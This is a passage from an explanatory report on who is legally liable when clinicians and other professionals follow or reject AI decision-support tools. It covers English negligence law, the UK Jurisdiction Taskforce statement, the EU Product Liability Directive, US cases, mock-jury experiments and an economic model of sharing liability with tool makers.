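Hilbert acknowledges that responsibility may be hard to establish when several companies shaped a system, the evidence is inside it, or someone has modified it since. Better records could help with all of these, but not with a case the Lamarr Institute describes. In that case, developers test a recruitment system for bias and find none, an independent body certifies it, and it still discriminates against applicants with a rare combination of race and gender. Everyone took reasonable care, so perhaps nobody deserves blame. The applicants could still receive compensation. Hilbert points to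 vaccine injury funds, which pay without establishing fault, and Zeiser mentions proposals for someone to accept responsibility in advance.

Another reply is that users remain responsible for how far they rely on a tool. A user who cannot assess a particular output can still ask what the tool is bad at, check the cases where it is weakest and refuse to use it for others. Zeiser notes that someone who cannot explain a decision because she relied on an opaque system may still deserve blame for negligence. The loan officer is at fault in this way, but the dairy operator is not, unless he had grounds for suspicion, because obeying the alerts was a good policy that happened to turn out badly.

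This reply is convincing only if the user can choose how much to rely on the tool. A radiologist with too little time to read each scan properly has not made that choice, and neither has an employee who risks discipline for departing from a projection. A bank that orders its loan officers to accept every score has made that choice for them, so it is mainly to blame when the score is wrong about people with irregular incomes.

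## Who is legally liable when following the tool causes harm?

Suppose the bleed detector leaves a stroke patient's scan unmarked. The radiologist glances at the scan and reports no bleeding, a doctor relies on her report and gives t-PA, and the patient suffers severe brain damage. The patient could sue the radiologist, the hospital that employs her or the company that made the tool, but not the software itself, because it is not a legal person.

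A harmed patient will probably sue for negligence. To win, he has to show that the defendant owed him a duty of care and breached it by falling below the standard of care, and that the breach caused a loss the law compensates. Under strict liability he would not have to prove carelessness, but it applies to fewer defendants and fewer kinds of harm.

English courts do not seem to have applied the law of negligence to an AI failure yet. The fullest guide to how they might do so is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement from July 2026, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The Taskforce is a group of judges, lawyers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. Matthew Lavy led the drafting, working with Munden and colleagues and consulting a wider expert group. He told the Law Gazette that they deliberately described the law as it is and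 gave no opinion on what it should be. The Statement does not bind any court, although Mishcon de Reya expects judges to find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026).

### The radiologist

A radiologist owes her patient a duty of care whether or not she uses software to read the scan. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* attributes this example to the Taskforce.

Breach is harder to establish. Since *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), English courts have asked whether a responsible body of professionals in the same field would have accepted what the defendant did. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) added that this body's opinion must withstand logical analysis. A wrong report is therefore not necessarily negligent. If responsible radiologists would also have passed the scan after reading it as she did, the claim against her fails, however serious the injury.

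Following a tool can be careful or careless under this test. The Taskforce expects that professionals will often be negligent if they do not understand the tool, choose an unsuitable one or fail to oversee its outputs. Whether the radiologist who only glanced at the scan was negligent depends partly on how much other radiologists defer to the software. She probably was if her colleagues would say that an unmarked scan still needs a full reading. But if responsible hospitals began letting software clear routine scans, the same glance might be acceptable.

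A doctor might also disagree with the tool and be wrong. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) leaves open whether a doctor could be in breach of duty for deciding otherwise when a system diagnoses a tumour and recommends chemotherapy. Under *Bolam*, she could defend her decision if responsible colleagues would have read the images as she did, but this defence would become harder as evidence grew that the system was better than they were. Good notes would help her. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) advises clinicians who consult chatbots to record why they used the tool, what they asked it, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it.

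The Taskforce also thinks that professionals could be negligent for failing to use AI. One of its examples is a radiologist who does not use a system that is effective at finding cancerous tumours. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) quotes another, a solicitor who fails to tell a client that AI could help review a large volume of documents. A&O Shearman objects that if several tools suit a task, the professional should be free to choose between them, and it expects liability only where the choice could make a major difference to the outcome. While a tool is new, responsible professionals will probably disagree about it, and *Bolam* then protects both those who use it and those who do not. A radiologist also cannot use a tool that her hospital has not bought, so the patient may have a better argument against the hospital.

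The patient must then prove causation, usually by showing that he would probably have avoided the injury without the breach. He can succeed if a careful reading would probably have revealed the bleed, because the doctor would then have withheld t-PA. But if the bleed was so faint that most careful radiologists would have missed it, the radiologist's haste did not legally cause the injury.

This requirement affects commission and omission errors differently. Suppose a radiologist carelessly accepts a false alarm, so the patient goes without t-PA, and the drug would have given one in ten such patients a good recovery they otherwise missed. No individual patient could show that the drug would probably have helped him. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords refused to compensate a patient for losing a chance of a better medical outcome. If 100 patients suffered this commission error, about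 ten would be worse off and perhaps none could recover damages. A patient harmed by t-PA after an omission error can more easily show that the mistake caused his injury.

Even a patient who proves causation receives compensation only for the harm the breach added. If his stroke would have left him partly disabled anyway, the court has to estimate how much worse the bleeding made his disability.

### The hospital

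If the radiologist was negligent, her employer will normally have to pay. An employer is vicariously liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. But nobody is vicariously liable for an AI, because this liability requires a wrong by another legal person, and software cannot commit one. If the radiologist relied on the tool reasonably and the tool was mistaken, the hospital is not vicariously liable for the error.

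The hospital also has its own duty to take reasonable care in buying and testing tools and in training the staff who use them. The patient could argue that the hospital bought an unproven detector, ignored reports of missed bleeds, or gave radiologists so many scans that they had to trust the software. A claim against the radiologist alone would leave out these management decisions.

An organisation cannot discharge a non-delegable duty by giving the work to someone else. Such duties include an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to its patients. In the Taskforce's example, an NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals, buys a diagnostic tool from an outside developer. The trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect, because diagnosis is part of the care it has undertaken to provide. According to A&O Shearman, the trust could be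 liable even if it had taken all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. It could then try to recover some of the compensation from the developer under their contract or under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, which lets people liable for the same damage share the cost.

The Taskforce added this analysis after consulting on a draft. It partly addresses the Law Commission's 2025 warning that it might be hard to sue a healthcare provider for negligence if the provider used a tool as intended and otherwise acted reasonably.

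No court has settled how far the trust's non-delegable duty extends when it uses AI. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court treated a non-delegable duty as a duty to make sure that whoever does the work does it carefully. On that reading, the trust is liable if the developer tested its detector carelessly. But any detector is likely to miss some bleeds, however well it is built, and the one in the multi-hospital study missed about four in 100. If nobody was careless, it is doubtful that anyone breached the duty.

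In other cases, several people may have been careless at once. Perhaps the developer trained the detector on too few examples of small bleeds, the hospital overloaded the rota and the radiologist hurried. Each might argue that the injury would have happened even without its own mistake. Courts can sometimes deal with this by asking whether a defendant materially contributed to the damage. Mishcon de Reya explains that this principle applies where several parties each breached a duty and contributed to a single harm, although no one contribution was necessary or sufficient for it. Mandagere adds that the harm must have been impossible without their combined wrongdoing. The Taskforce sees no reason in principle why this could not apply to AI.

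The patient may also lack evidence, because nobody kept a record of what the tool displayed or which version was running. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), a seaman with hearing loss could not prove how noisy his ships had been, because his employer had failed to measure the noise. The Court of Appeal held that judges should then view the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically. The Taskforce suggests that a court might do the same if a developer should have logged certain inputs, or a professional should have written down her view of an output's reliability. This helps the patient only if the defendant had a duty to keep the record.

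Experts could fill some of the gaps by running the same scan through the same version of the software with different settings, but they cannot repeat the radiologist's reading because she now knows there was a bleed.

If nobody can explain the output even with full records, the patient might rely on *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). People with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, could not prove which employer had exposed them to the fibres. The House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer's breach to have materially increased the risk. According to A&O Shearman, courts have not used this approach outside personal injury. A brain injury is a personal injury, but a judge would still have to accept that the inability to explain an algorithm's output is similar to the limits of medical knowledge about asbestos.

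Defendants have a partial defence if the claimant's own carelessness contributed to the harm. The Taskforce gives the example of a driver who follows an AI-planned route despite knowing that it has serious hazards and that another route would avoid them. A court would probably reduce the driver's damages for this contributory negligence. A patient being scanned has seldom been careless in this way, and the radiologist's mistake does not count as the patient's. The defence matters more when a business sues its supplier after ignoring warnings or failing to step in when errors first appeared.

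### The tool's maker

The developer will probably argue that it sold an aid for a trained radiologist, who was there to catch the aid's mistakes. This argument has some force in English law. As Pinsent Masons summarises it, the Taskforce's view is that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm it causes when operating autonomously. A detector that only marks scans has little autonomy.

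But the Taskforce thinks the developer of a scan-reading application may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the application's outputs were likely to contain harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to detect. It cites *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), in which the Supreme Court of Canada held the maker of a breast implant liable for failing to warn the patient's surgeon adequately that implants could rupture. The surgeon's involvement did not protect the company, because it knew more about the danger than he did.

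Many applications use a general-purpose model from another company. The Taskforce considers that company unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of its model, because customers can use it in so many ways. The patient would therefore have a stronger claim against the firm that turned the model into a bleed detector.

The patient still has to prove that the developer was careless. A machine-learning system develops its own way of telling scans apart, so there may be no line of code to criticise. Mandagere expects courts to look at what data the developer used and how it tested the results. The patient may lose if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure hard to predict.

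The Taskforce suggests that a developer that issues updates to reduce risks after launch may be more likely to have taken on a duty of care. A&O Shearman calls this surprising, since it could discourage updates, but thinks developers have a stronger incentive to issue them. A developer that leaves a known fault in place makes injuries more likely and, if it turns out to owe a duty anyway, may have breached it.

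The Consumer Protection Act 1987 provides for strict liability, but it normally covers software only if the software is part of a physical product. Clyde & Co suggests that AI built into radiology equipment might qualify, while a chatbot would not. So a patient might be able to claim without proving fault if the bleed detector was built into the scanner, but not if the hospital ran the same detector as an online service, even if it was equally likely to miss a bleed either way.

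The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation, which opened in October 2026, proposes to remove this distinction by treating software and AI systems as products however people receive them. The consultation closes in January 2027, and the Commission expects to make final recommendations late that year. Parliament would then have to change the law for them to take effect.

### Strict liability for software in the EU

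The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product-liability rules from 1985 and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It covers software supplied as a cloud service and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. If a hospital in Germany used an AI bleed detector first marketed in 2027, a patient could claim against the provider without showing that the provider had been careless.

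He would have to prove that the detector was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that courts may consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release and the effect of updates under the manufacturer's control.

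This test could be hard to apply to a tool known to be imperfect. A missed bleed does not by itself prove a defect if the maker accurately stated that its detector misses four in 100. The patient's case would be stronger if the detector missed a much higher share of bleeds in people like him, or if an update had made it worse.

The Directive helps claimants prove their case. Once a patient has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant documents, with safeguards for trade secrets. Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive* explains that a court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if the patient shows that the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the harm he suffered. The court must also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned during ordinary use. Once a defect is established,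 the court presumes that it caused the damage if such a defect typically causes that kind of damage.

A further rule covers technically complex cases. If the patient faces excessive difficulty, even after disclosure, in proving that the tool was defective or that the defect caused the harm, he need only show that this is likely. The court then presumes it, and the company can try to prove otherwise. National courts have yet to decide how this threshold differs from ordinary proof. The rule could help a great deal in countries where claimants normally have to convince the judge almost completely, but it may add little where they need only show that something is more likely than not.

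A company also cannot reduce what it owes the patient by pointing out that the radiologist should have noticed the error. If a defect and a third party's mistake both caused the injury, the company remains liable to the patient for the full amount, although it may be able to recover a share from the hospital. The company cannot limit this liability through its terms of sale either.

| | England now | Law Commission's proposal | EU Directive |
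|---|---|---|---|
| Software supplied on its own | Probably not a product | Product | Product |
| Proof of a defect | Claimant must prove it | Presumption in exceptionally difficult cases | Several presumptions, plus disclosure |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Not covered | Covered | Covered unless used professionally |
| Final time limit for injuries that emerge late | 10 years | 25 years | 25 years |

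The Directive's main limit is the kinds of harm it covers. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and some loss of data. They cannot claim for purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy alone. Companies cannot claim at all, and nobody can claim for property used only for work. A job applicant whom software unfairly ranked last would get nothing, and neither would parents like the Dutch families who had to repay their childcare benefits, unless they also suffered a recognised injury. The Directive also does not apply to hospitals and employers that merely use a tool.

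Member states had until 9 December 2026 to pass laws putting the Directive into effect, and many were slow. According to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, only Hungary had adopted its law by June, while ten other states had published drafts, some of which interpreted the text differently. Ireland said it would meet the deadline but had not published a draft when Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) appeared on 4 December. Delay matters to patients because a directive does not by itself let one private party sue another. Until a state passes its law, its courts can interpret existing rules in line with the Directive only as far as the wording of those rules allows.

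A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped people sue those who use AI carelessly. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, would have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the AI's output. Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, reports that the Commission formally withdrew the draft in the second half of 2025, during a wider reconsideration of regulation. Claims based on fault therefore depend on each country's law. A patient suing a German hospital and a French one over the same mistake might face different rules of proof, and the new Directive's presumptions would not apply to either hospital.

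The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI but does not provide compensation, so it does not fill this gap. A breach of its safety rules could trigger the presumption of a defect, but many of these rules are not yet in force. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed many duties for high-risk systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for some systems inside regulated products. In the meantime, a patient could still rely on a breach of the rules for medical devices.

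### When the maker says that the user could have checked

In June 2026 a court in Munich rejected Google's defence that users can check its AI summaries for themselves. Makers of decision-support tools could use the same defence. But a radiologist is trained and employed to read scans, whereas a member of the public has no duty to verify a summary, so a court that rejected the defence for AI summaries could still give it some weight for a radiology tool.

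English lawyers place more weight on what the provider told the user. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce thinks a court would probably treat a chatbot's statements as the business's own if the business presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority. A provider is less likely to be responsible for what the output says if it clearly labels the output as AI-generated and states that it has not reviewed it. It may still be making an implied claim about how well it developed and tested the tool.

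Makers of medical products in the United States have a well-established defence called the learned-intermediary doctrine. The rules vary by state, but the maker of a prescription drug or device can usually fulfil its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who then decides what is suitable for the patient. If courts extend the doctrine to diagnostic software, a developer that had told radiologists about its detector's weaknesses could defeat a patient's claim that nobody had warned him.

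The doctrine makes most sense if the doctor can act on the warning. A surgeon who knows that a drug is dangerous for people with kidney disease can check the patient's kidneys. But a radiologist who knows that a detector misses some bleeds still does not know which unmarked scans contain one, and if she has to reread them all, the tool saves her little time. A warning about a particular weakness, such as small bleeds near the skull, would be much more useful. The doctrine also applies only to claims that a warning was inadequate, so the patient might still argue that the design was defective.

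For that he would probably need to persuade a court that software is a product. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), an influential summary of US law, defines products mainly as tangible goods, but allows for other things that people distribute and use similarly. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued over a risk-assessment tool that New Jersey courts used in bail decisions, after a man released under the system allegedly killed her son. A federal appeals court held that the tool was not a product, partly because information and recommendations are not products.

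In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida took a different approach to a chatbot, letting product-liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. This distinction is hard to draw for decision-support tools. A patient could describe the missed bleed as a flaw in the detector's design, while its maker would call it wrong information.

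Plaintiffs can also sue a vendor under US discrimination law. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, says he applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software to screen candidates. In *Mobley v. Workday*, he argues that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers control their own hiring.

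The federal laws he relies on allow claims against an employer's agents as well as the employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. In May 2025, she preliminarily allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

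The alleged agent is Workday, a company that can be sued, so the theory does not require treating the software as a person or a product. It could apply to vendors whose customers treat a ranking as final, even if those customers formally make the decision. It would be harder to use against a vendor whose software only displayed applications for a recruiter to read, because the employer would have delegated little of the decision. The theory also offers little help to the stroke patient, whose complaint is about a missed diagnosis, not discrimination.

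### Is the law clear enough?

The Taskforce concludes that English law can deal with harm from AI without a special liability regime. It argues that courts have long dealt with the same difficulties, including complex supply chains, hidden defects and scientific uncertainty, and can extend earlier decisions to AI by analogy. Lavy told the Law Gazette that most real cases involve a person or organisation that chose to use AI, so there will usually be someone to hold liable. Lavy acknowledged two possible "liability gaps": harm from a reasonable use of AI, and harm whose cause nobody can prove. Lavy said that certainty on the second might have to wait for court decisions, but regarded that gap as more theoretical than real.

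The Law Commission was less confident in 2025. It thought existing law might well identify who could be liable, but called the duties of each company in the supply chain "presently unclear". It also said that a victim may need expensive experts to find out why a system produced an output, and that the developer may protect the necessary data as a trade secret. The hospital may not have those data either. If it cannot explain what the tool did, it may struggle to defend its own conduct or recover money from the developer.

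These views are partly compatible. The Taskforce mainly considers whether courts have rules they could apply, while the Law Commission also considers whether victims could use them. A patient may have a good claim worth £50,000 but be unable to bring it if the experts would cost £80,000. MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* reports a much harsher finding by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, that the law in England and Wales gives people and businesses "no meaningful protection" against harm from AI assistants. That finding concerns general assistants, so it is weaker evidence about hospital tools, where a public body may owe a non-delegable duty.

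Contracts make the outcome harder to foresee for organisations than for patients. The Taskforce expects contracts to determine most disputes between companies in the supply chain, and a developer of a general-purpose model may use them to exclude liability for its customers' particular uses. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law* says AI vendors have been reluctant to offer detailed cover for what happens downstream. Firms that build applications can then be in what A&O Shearman calls the "squeezed middle", where customers demand protection from them that the firms' own suppliers will not give.

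Suppose a court awards the patient £4 million against the hospital and considers the developer responsible for half. Without a contract, the hospital could recover £2 million from the developer. If a valid term in their contract caps the developer's liability at £500,000, the hospital pays £3.5 million. The patient receives the same amount either way, but the cap gives the developer less reason to prevent future errors. A hospital could negotiate a higher cap for a tool built to its requirements, though this may be difficult with a standard product. Farrer & Co's *Liability for AI in the supply chain* warns that an organisation which uses off-the-shelf AI for critical decisions may be considered responsible for its own loss. It also advises buyers to consider whether the supplier has insurance, since the supplier may not have enough money to pay what it owes.

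The Taskforce's conclusion is most convincing for physical injury in an NHS hospital, where the patient has an obvious defendant that can pay. It is less convincing for purely financial losses, which English negligence law compensates only in limited circumstances, such as when the defendant has assumed responsibility for the claimant's interests. Whittaker points out in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the Statement also leaves out data protection and issues arising from public authorities' use of AI. Its assurance therefore does not cover many decisions about benefits or policing.

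Even if every rule is clear, a patient may go uncompensated because the developer, the hospital and the radiologist may all have taken reasonable care. The Law Commission observes that the law already provides no remedy for some harms that people cause, so a gap is not necessarily a fault in the law. Whether the law should close this gap depends on whether patients or the organisations that benefit from the tool should bear the losses from errors that reasonable care does not prevent.

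## Does fear of being sued push professionals to follow the tool?

A patient can sue a doctor for following bad advice from software or for rejecting good advice from it. Whether fear of a lawsuit makes doctors defer depends on which mistake they expect a court to treat more harshly. Price, Gerke and Cohen thought in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that US law would keep doctors close to customary treatment, whatever the software recommended. Later experiments with mock jurors suggest that agreeing with the software also offers some protection.

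### Following advice and following custom

Price and colleagues considered an AI that recommends a dose of a drug for ovarian cancer. *AI on Call* (Dai and Singh, 2021) gives the standard dose in this example as 15 mg per kilogram of body weight every three weeks, and the nonstandard dose as 75 mg. The AI can recommend either dose, its advice can be right or wrong for the patient, and the doctor can follow or reject it, which makes eight scenarios.

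If the treatment works, the patient has no injury to sue over. If it harms her, malpractice law usually protects a doctor who gave the standard dose, because other competent doctors would have done the same.

| | Doctor follows the advice | Doctor rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends the standard dose | Gives the standard dose: usually safe from liability | Gives another dose: risks liability if it causes harm |
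| AI recommends a nonstandard dose | Gives the nonstandard dose: risks liability if it causes harm | Gives the standard dose: usually safe from liability |

On this analysis, the doctor's legal risk depends on the dose, whatever the AI recommended. Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports that Price and colleagues concluded that the safest legal use of AI was to confirm decisions doctors would have made anyway. Fear of lawsuits would then push doctors to follow the AI only when it recommended the usual treatment. A doctor whose AI recommended five times the usual dose would have a legal reason to refuse, even if the AI was right about that patient.

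Price and colleagues expected this to change. HealthExec quotes their prediction that courts would accept reliance on AI as a defence for unusual treatment well before holding doctors liable for rejecting its advice.

### How mock jurors judged a drug dose

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested the analysis on 2,000 US adults. The results cover 1,356 of them, after exclusions for failed comprehension checks and other reasons. Each participant read one of four versions of the ovarian cancer case, one for each cell of the table above. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated, on a scale from one to seven, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

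Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults. They also recruited 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the judge appoints. A higher rating means that the doctor seemed more reasonable, and so less likely to be liable:

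| AI's advice | Doctor's response | US adults (Tobia) | US adults (Tacconelli) | German physicians (Tacconelli) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard dose | Followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

In Tobia's experiment, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if it had not, so the score did not depend on the dose alone. Doctors who followed nonstandard advice scored slightly better than those who rejected it, although Price and colleagues had considered following it riskier. In the newer US sample, those two responses did not differ significantly. So the evidence that deferring protects a doctor is good when the AI recommends the usual treatment, and weak when it recommends something else.

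Tobia and colleagues predicted that the legal incentive to accept AI advice would strengthen as the technology became more common. So far, the penalty for rejecting standard advice has instead fallen, from 1.9 points in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023. The question's wording changed between the experiments, which may explain part of the fall.

The German physicians considered it equally reasonable to follow the AI's advice whether the dose was standard or not. If court-appointed experts think the same way, German doctors may be better protected legally than American doctors when they follow unusual advice. But these physicians worked at four academic hospitals and may not be typical of the experts courts appoint.

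In both experiments, whenever the doctor rejected the AI's advice, the doctor's own choice caused the harm, so the AI turned out to be right. Participants were therefore comparing a doctor misled by bad advice with one who had ignored good advice. Real lawsuits have the same bias. Successful overrides rarely reach court, because the patient usually has no injury to sue over.

### How they judged a missed bleed

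A radiologist reading a brain scan can err by missing something, and following standard practice protects her less than it protects a doctor who prescribes a standard dose. In a Brown University mock-jury experiment led by Michael Bernstein, with 1,334 participants, 72.9% found against the radiologist when the AI had flagged the bleed she missed, compared with 50.0% when the AI had missed it too. Telling participants that the AI had a high false-alarm rate removed most of this difference, presumably because it gave the radiologist a good reason to dismiss the flag.

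The follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, had 282 participants. Of the 142 who were told that the radiologist had read the scan only with the AI's flag in view, 106 (75%) found against the radiologist. Of the 140 who were told that the radiologist had also read it beforehand without the AI, 74 (53%) did. The 53% is close to the 50% who found against the radiologist in the earlier experiment when the AI had also missed the bleed.

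According to Penn State, the researchers did not explore why the extra reading helped. Jurors may have given the radiologist credit for reading the scan twice, or for forming her own view before the AI could influence it. If the second explanation is right, a hospital could get the same benefit by having radiologists record an opinion before they see the AI's result. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) adds that the study did not test cases in which the AI also missed the bleed.

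These figures give a rough idea of how strongly the law might pull a radiologist towards agreement. Suppose she disagrees with the AI, and treat the jurors' votes as her chance of losing a lawsuit: 73% if she wrongly overrides it and 50% if she wrongly goes along with it. If both mistakes are equally harmful and equally likely to lead to a lawsuit, overriding is legally safer only when the probability that the AI is wrong exceeds

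0.73 / (0.73 + 0.50) ≈ 59%

If she puts that probability at 55%, she would do better in court by agreeing with advice that she thinks is probably wrong.

The legal pressure to follow the AI is likely to be stronger when it flags something. A radiologist who accepts a false alarm may deprive a stroke patient of t-PA, but the patient will often be unable to prove that the drug would have helped. If her chance of losing a lawsuit over the false alarm is only 10%, she needs to be about 88% sure that the flag is wrong before dismissing it becomes legally safer than accepting it. Agreeing with an AI that has flagged nothing protects her much less, since half of the mock jurors still found against her. Fear of being sued should therefore produce more unnecessary findings and follow-up scans than missed bleeds.

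### What vignettes leave out

Mock jurors read a short summary and answer alone. At a real trial, each side calls medical experts, the judge explains the law, and the jurors deliberate. Expert testimony could weaken an AI flag's effect on jurors, for instance by showing that many careful radiologists would have dismissed the flag. It could also strengthen the effect if an expert pointed to the exact spot the AI had marked.

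Many disputes never reach a jury. In England, judges decide clinical negligence claims without juries. A US judge can end a case early if the doctor indisputably followed standard care, which would protect some doctors whom Tobia's participants rated poorly for rejecting nonstandard advice. Most US claims settle, although the parties bargain with a likely verdict in mind. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the study of 282 jurors, said in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* that such results can help hospitals decide whether to settle a case or buy an AI product.

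Few real verdicts are available to compare with the experiments. Stanford HAI (2024) analysed 51 cases of physical injury involving AI or other software, and described the case law as sparse. Some cases involved doctors using software in treatment decisions, but others were about faulty medical devices or systems for managing care. Sánchez cites a September 2026 article by Sokol reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

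### Do doctors agree with AI to protect themselves?

Liability can influence doctors only through what they think courts will do. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study about psychiatry, participants worried about their legal position if their own assessment differed from the AI's. But one participant expected the psychiatrist to take the blame if she trusted the software and the patient died by suicide. Fear of being sued gives a doctor with both worries no obvious reason to defer to the AI.

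Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023) explains that doctors may avoid using AI in very uncertain cases, because they would take on a legal risk if they then departed from its recommendation. Those may be the cases where a second opinion is most useful. Radiologists can't avoid the AI if their hospital runs it on every scan.

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested whether radiologists agree with AI more often when it leaves a record. Five radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in several sessions at least a month apart, and decided which patients needed a follow-up CT scan. The researchers invented the AI's results and made 12 of them wrong. Before one session they told the radiologists that the results would stay in the patient's file, and before another that nobody would save them. On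 the 12 X-rays with wrong results, the error rates were:

| Error | No AI | AI result not saved | AI result saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary follow-up after a false alarm | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |
| Missed cancer after a false all-clear | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

Saving the result raised unnecessary follow-ups by 5.5 percentage points, or about two of the 40 decisions the radiologists made on false alarms. The increase in missed cancers could have been due to chance. Wrong advice did far more damage than saving the result, since both kinds of error rose steeply even when the AI's result would not be saved. Most of the deference in this experiment therefore seems to have come from the advice itself, not from fear of liability. But the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient could sue them, so that fear may have a larger effect in real practice.

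### Sharing liability with the maker

A legislature could make the tool's maker pay part of the compensation. This would give the maker more reason to prevent errors but the user less reason to look for them. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) use a mathematical model in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* to work out when the first effect outweighs the second.

The model has a policymaker, a company with a monopoly on the tool, and a user whose decision may harm someone else. The policymaker moves first and sets α, the share of liability that falls on the user. The company then chooses a price and an accuracy q, the probability that the tool's prediction is right. The user decides whether to buy the tool, sees its prediction and chooses how hard to think before acting.

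Suppose the decision is whether to give a patient a risky treatment. The tool predicts whether he has the disease, and the doctor judges whether treatment would benefit him if he does. She treats him if the prediction is positive, unless she discovers that treatment would bring no benefit. After a positive prediction, the expected harm from treating someone who does not have the disease is

(1 − q) × (1 − e(1 − v)) × c

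where c is the harm, v is the chance that treatment would benefit a patient with the disease, and e is the doctor's effort, measured as her chance of finding out whether it would.

Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time, v is 50% and c is $100,000. Raising e by one percentage point then prevents $50 of expected harm. A doctor who bears all the liability and knows the tool's accuracy will make that effort if it costs her less than $50. If automation bias leads her to believe the tool is right 95% of the time, the effort seems worth only $25. If the maker also takes half the liability, it seems worth only $12.50 to her. The direct effect of sharing liability is therefore to make an overconfident user even less careful.

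Obidzinski and Oytana find that a user without automation bias should bear all the liability. She will pay more for a tool that saves her more in compensation, so the maker profits from every worthwhile improvement and has the right incentive to invest. When she has the bias, the price she will pay depends on how accurate she believes the tool is. If improving accuracy from 90% to 92% raises her estimate only from 95% to 96%, she pays for half of the improvement and the maker invests too little. If the same improvement raises her estimate by three points, she pays too much and the maker spends more on accuracy than it is worth.

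Giving the maker a share of the liability can then reduce the total cost of errors, accuracy and effort, but only under certain conditions. If users overvalue improvements, the maker spends too much on accuracy, and a small share of the liability leads it to spend less. The tool becomes less accurate, which gives users more reason to think for themselves, and this may outweigh the drop in effort caused by their reduced liability. If users undervalue improvements, the tool is already too inaccurate. Giving the maker a share of the liability may make it even less accurate, or make it more accurate and lead users to make even less effort.

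Users probably undervalue improvements to very accurate tools, because nobody can believe that a tool is right more than 100% of the time. If a tool is right in 98% of cases and users think the figure is 99.5%, perfecting it adds two percentage points to its real accuracy but at most half a point to their estimate. For such tools, the model yields no general conclusion about whether the maker should share liability.

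Obidzinski and Oytana also consider holding the maker liable only if its tool falls below a minimum accuracy. Courts might struggle to set that minimum or to tell whether the maker had invested enough. Correcting users' beliefs would address the bias directly, but a monopolist has no reason to tell customers they overestimate its product.

In the model, the user buys the tool herself, whereas a hospital usually buys it for its radiologists. The model also leaves out the fear of overriding. Its doctor can decline to treat after a positive prediction without extra penalty, and she can never treat after a negative one. It addresses a user who thinks too little, while the mock-jury results concern a radiologist who has looked carefully, disagrees with the AI and worries about how that will look in court. Sharing liability with the maker would not necessarily help her. If the maker paid half of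 the compensation after either mistake, she would owe less, but the 59% threshold for overriding the AI would not change.

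## When does the law treat a human's decision as automated?

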